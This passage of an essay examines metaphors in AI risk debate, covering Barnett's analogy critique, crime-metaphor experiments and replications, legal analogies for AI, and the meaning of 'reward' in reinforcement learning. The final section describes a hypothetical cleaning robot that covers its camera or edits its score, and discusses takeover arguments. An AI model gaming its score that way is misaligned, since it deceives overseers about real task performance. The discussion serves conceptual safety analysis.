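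Keeping track of two meanings also takes effort, and one participant admitted they couldn't do it when tired. Asking for a definition may not help, since people often give one that doesn't match how they use the word. An example can be easier to examine than a definition. Someone who says that "unbounded optimization" leads to a takeover might describe an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and turns every available resource into them. A critic can then ask why anyone would expect a real AI to want something in this way.

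Literal language can also give a false impression of precision. One reply to Turner argued that nobody yet knows what agency is, and that replacing "agent" with "system trained by reinforcement learning" only changes the subject. Boyd similarly defended metaphors that name something before people can describe it literally. Both are good reasons to keep using some of these words, but not to draw conclusions from them.

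### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In 2024, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, criticised explicit comparisons of future AI to such things as aliens, engineered viruses and the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett argued that these analogies give the impression of a specific, credible model of AI where none exists. They can help to explain an idea, but they are weak arguments unless someone collects all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and counts how they turned out.

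In one of Barnett's examples, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why Cotra hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that good behaviour early on doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, but not how likely a change is. Suppose people have raised ten kinds of animal at home and two became dangerous. A writer could make danger seem certain by mentioning only the chimpanzee, or negligible by mentioning only the retriever. The full count gives a rate of 20%, which is informative only if an AI resembles a typical animal on the list.

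Several commenters replied that readers can at least see the assumptions behind an open analogy. Barnett had also described a future in which AIs are "born directly into our society", interact with people constantly and befriend hundreds of millions of them. One commenter thought this description made readers think of children, although it gave no technical reason to expect such AIs to be safe. If the passage had first described alien minds, the same details would have sounded alarming. Barnett answered that the passage was deliberately evocative and not part of the argument.

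Others noted that AI optimists use analogies too, for example when they argue that aligning an AI is like raising a person but easier, because developers can adjust its weights. Another commenter objected to asking what AI resembles overall. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to vibrating strings, and this is reasonable even though the two are mostly very different, because the comparison makes a limited point. This answers anyone who rejects an analogy because of an irrelevant difference, but it doesn't answer Barnett's main objection, since a claim about the probability of disaster needs more evidence than one comparison can provide.

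*Too Many Metaphors*, a 2025 essay, makes a practical case for plain language. It describes a four-hour debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky compared advanced AI to European settlers in America, among other things. The essay recommends instead saying directly that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Its writer had worked with students who dismissed the whole subject because of comparisons like the one with settlers.

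In the discussion that followed, the writer described explaining the risk in plain terms to their father, who concluded that the danger was bad people using AI. An analogy made the point clearer: people who build a highway through an anthill don't hate the ants; they just don't care about them. Plain language can also be inaccurate. The essay refers to the "utility functions" of current AI systems, but a reader pointed out that these systems don't have them in the technical sense. Readers can mistake a loosely used technical term for fact, which is less likely with the anthill analogy.

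### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) tested whether metaphors affect judgement. Participants read a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but both versions gave the same statistics. The researchers asked what Addison should do and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and prisons, and reform, such as better schools and less poverty.

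They ran this version with 485 students and then four variations online. In the third experiment, participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. In the last two, participants chose which of four issues to investigate. The table gives the share who favoured enforcement.

| Experiment | "Beast" | "Virus" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% |
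| 2. One metaphorical word | 71% | 54% |
| 3. Synonym task, no metaphor in the report | 64% | 65% |
| 4. One word in the first sentence, choice of issue | 40% | 22% |
| 5. One word in the last sentence, choice of issue | 31% | 36% |

The third experiment suggests that thinking about beasts or viruses isn't enough to produce the effect. The fifth suggests that a metaphor needs to come early, so that it can influence how people understand the rest of the text. Most participants said the statistics had the greatest influence on them. Only 3% mentioned the metaphor in the first experiment and 15% in the fourth. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same researchers reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

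These experiments had not measured people's opinions beforehand or compared the metaphors with a neutral word in the same sentence. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments that included a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". In two of them, people ranked policies before and after reading. The metaphor made no significant difference in any of the four.

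The largest experiment had 1,026 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting a small effect. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), people who read crime described as a "beast" averaged 1.05, compared with 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading about crime at all had a larger effect, moving the average from 0.75 to 1.15 in the second experiment.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011 and 37 in 2014. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), they counted it as reform and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. Under this classification, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement, whereas under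 the old one "virus" readers had chosen it more often. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a reason to reclassify the policy, but the result is weak evidence because it reverses when that one policy switches categories.

They also ran an experiment in which readers could choose only police patrols or education reform, and 61.0% of "beast" readers and 53.4% of "virus" readers chose patrols. The reported p-value of 0.039 appears to come from testing whether more than half of all the choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In 2011 the researchers had found that the metaphor mattered more than political party, with gaps of 18 to 22 points between metaphor groups and 8 points between parties. In the 2015 experiment, the metaphor groups differed by less than 8 points, and Republicans and Democrats differed by 22.

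Later studies also gave mixed results. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found the original effect among 115 people, but only with a one-tailed test, which is more lenient, and after excluding answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (2023) compared calling fraud an enemy, a virus or an issue. The wording didn't affect support for policies, though in one experiment the enemy metaphor made fraud seem more severe to people who had never experienced it. Meta-analyses of many other topics have found that metaphors make messages slightly more persuasive on average, though the effect varied widely between studies. The crime experiments therefore give some support to a small effect under certain conditions, but not to the large effect reported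 in 2011.

### Metaphors for AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed 815 people before and after they read material about AI. The researchers randomly varied whether the material described AI in human terms. This wording didn't substantially change people's views, but a text about the dangers of AI did. The result suggests that what a text claims can matter more than whether it uses human terms. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), however, describing language models as companions changed which mental abilities people thought the models had.

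*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected about 12,000 responses in which Americans gave their own metaphors for AI and identified 20 dominant ones. These metaphors explained only 3% of the variation in trust and 2% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI beyond what demographics and frequency of AI use explained. The direction of causation is also unclear, since someone who already trusts AI may be more likely to call it a friend.

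These studies tested members of the public, often after they had read a single short text. They are poor evidence about researchers, who may be better at separating a term from its everyday meaning but may also use the same metaphor for years.

### Analogies in law and policy

Metaphors may affect institutions more than they affect individual readers. Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, from "brain" and "tool" to "alien" and "the new electricity". He argues that analogies can influence a technology at five stages, by shaping what people invent, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers describe the options, and how legislators and courts respond.

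For over a decade, the US military called the internet and related systems "cyberspace" and treated them as another domain of conflict, like land or sea. According to Maas, this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Such cases show that metaphors and policies occur together, but it is hard to tell which came first, because officials may choose a metaphor that suits a policy they already want.

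The influence is clearer in court, where judges often have to decide which existing category a new technology belongs to. In the United States, Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that their users provide. A chatbot's developer may have some of this protection if a court treats the chatbot like a search engine, but may be liable for what the chatbot writes if the court decides that it creates content of its own. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures. Some people on the other side compared the generators to an inspector who takes measurements of artworks, which would make it easier to argue that training doesn't infringe copyright.

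An analogy can also hide a difference that matters for policy. Computer security experts often publish software flaws so that defenders can fix them. People have used this practice to argue for publishing AI research that could be misused. Maas points out that some AI systems exploit weaknesses in society, such as people's readiness to believe false messages, and a software update can't fix those.

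Maas also cites the 2011 crime study as evidence that metaphors have limited power, because most people who read that crime was a virus still favoured enforcement. Most did in the first two experiments, as the researchers originally scored them. But many people in the second experiment had asked for more police without saying what the police should do. When the researchers took into account what each of these people thought police were for, only 37% of "virus" readers favoured enforcement, compared with 59% of "beast" readers.

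Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that policymakers describe what AI systems do in operational terms, arguing that human terms can draw attention away from the companies and institutions responsible for a system. Operational descriptions would be useful in contracts and safety rules, but the law would still need analogies to decide whether a system counts as a product, a service or a publisher.

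### Four remedies for "reward"

People who dislike a borrowed word can replace it, define it, express it mathematically or list how its source and target differ. "Reward", one of Turner's terms, is a good test of these remedies because it has an exact technical meaning and a strong everyday one.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries various actions, and a scoring program gives each result a number called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. In one simple method, each weight *θ* changes by

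Δ*θ* = *α* × *R* × ∂ log *p* / ∂*θ*

where *R* is the reward, *p* is the probability that the model gave to the action it took, and *α* sets the size of the steps. Suppose a model with a single weight takes an action that had a probability of 50%. If *α* is 0.5 and the derivative is also 0.5, a reward of 2 increases the weight by 0.5. With the standard formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*θ*)), the action's probability rises to 62%. A reward of −2 would reduce it to 38%.

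In everyday language, a reward is something its recipient wants. This makes it easy to argue that an AI trained with reward will want reward, and that a powerful one will therefore take control of whatever provides it. Calling the reward, *R*, the "update multiplier" makes the flaw in this argument easier to see. Developers use this number to adjust the model's weights, and the model may never receive it as an input, so it doesn't follow that the model wants it. The new name has to be chosen carefully, because a term like "reinforcement signal" comes from the study of animal learning and could also suggest that the model wants it.

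We can't find out what a model has learned to pursue by changing the terms we use. A cleaning robot, for example, might be rewarded according to how little dust a camera detects. If the robot can't reach the camera or the computer that stores its score during training, several different aims would lead to the same behaviour.

| What the robot has learned | In training | If it can cover the camera | If it can also edit its score |
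|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of vacuuming | vacuums | vacuums | vacuums |
| To reduce dust | vacuums | vacuums | vacuums |
| To reduce the dust that the camera sees | vacuums | covers the camera | covers the camera |
| To increase its score | vacuums | covers the camera | edits the score |

The word "reward" draws attention to the last row, but dropping the word doesn't rule that row out. Turner and another researcher disagreed about how much the word matters to Cotra's argument that an AI trained on human feedback might eventually seize power. Turner thought that without the word, singling out particular long-term goals would be harder to justify. The other researcher replied that the argument would work equally well if "reward" became "whatever led to reinforcement in training". The robot example suggests that the argument can be made without the word, but that it needs a separate reason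 to expect the third or fourth row instead of the first two.

A definition has similar limits. A writer can state that "reward" means only the number *R* and then write that reinforcement learning "maximises reward". The phrase could mean that training tends to raise *R* or that the trained model tries to raise it, so the writer has to define "maximises" as well.

The formula shows that *R* affects the model by changing its weights. But it has no term for what the model wants, so it can't show whether the model wants reward.

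Listing the differences between the two things a metaphor compares is more informative when those differences bear on the inference being drawn. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes how Annoni and colleagues assessed the "digital twin" metaphor, the idea that a language model can faithfully copy someone's personality and values, in this way. They compared the behaviour, internal representations and conscious experience of models and people, and concluded that the metaphor was unjustified.

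The word "reward" naturally suggests a dog that learns tricks for treats. The dog wanted food before its training began, tastes each treat and may notice when the trainer has more. A network starts with no desire for a high score, may never receive its score, and is usually not scored after training ends. These differences undermine the inference that the network will want reward, but not the inference that training will make high-scoring behaviour more common. The differences may be smaller for a language model trained on text about how developers train it, because it can learn that scores exist and what tends to raise them.

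Researchers could test what a model pursues by telling it, without further training, that the scoring rule has changed. Suppose they say that longer answers now score higher, and a user then asks for a short one. If the model writes a long answer anyway, that is some evidence that it pursues the score. But it might have taken the new rule as an instruction from its developers, so the researchers would also need to test cases where the developers clearly don't want the behaviour that scores well.
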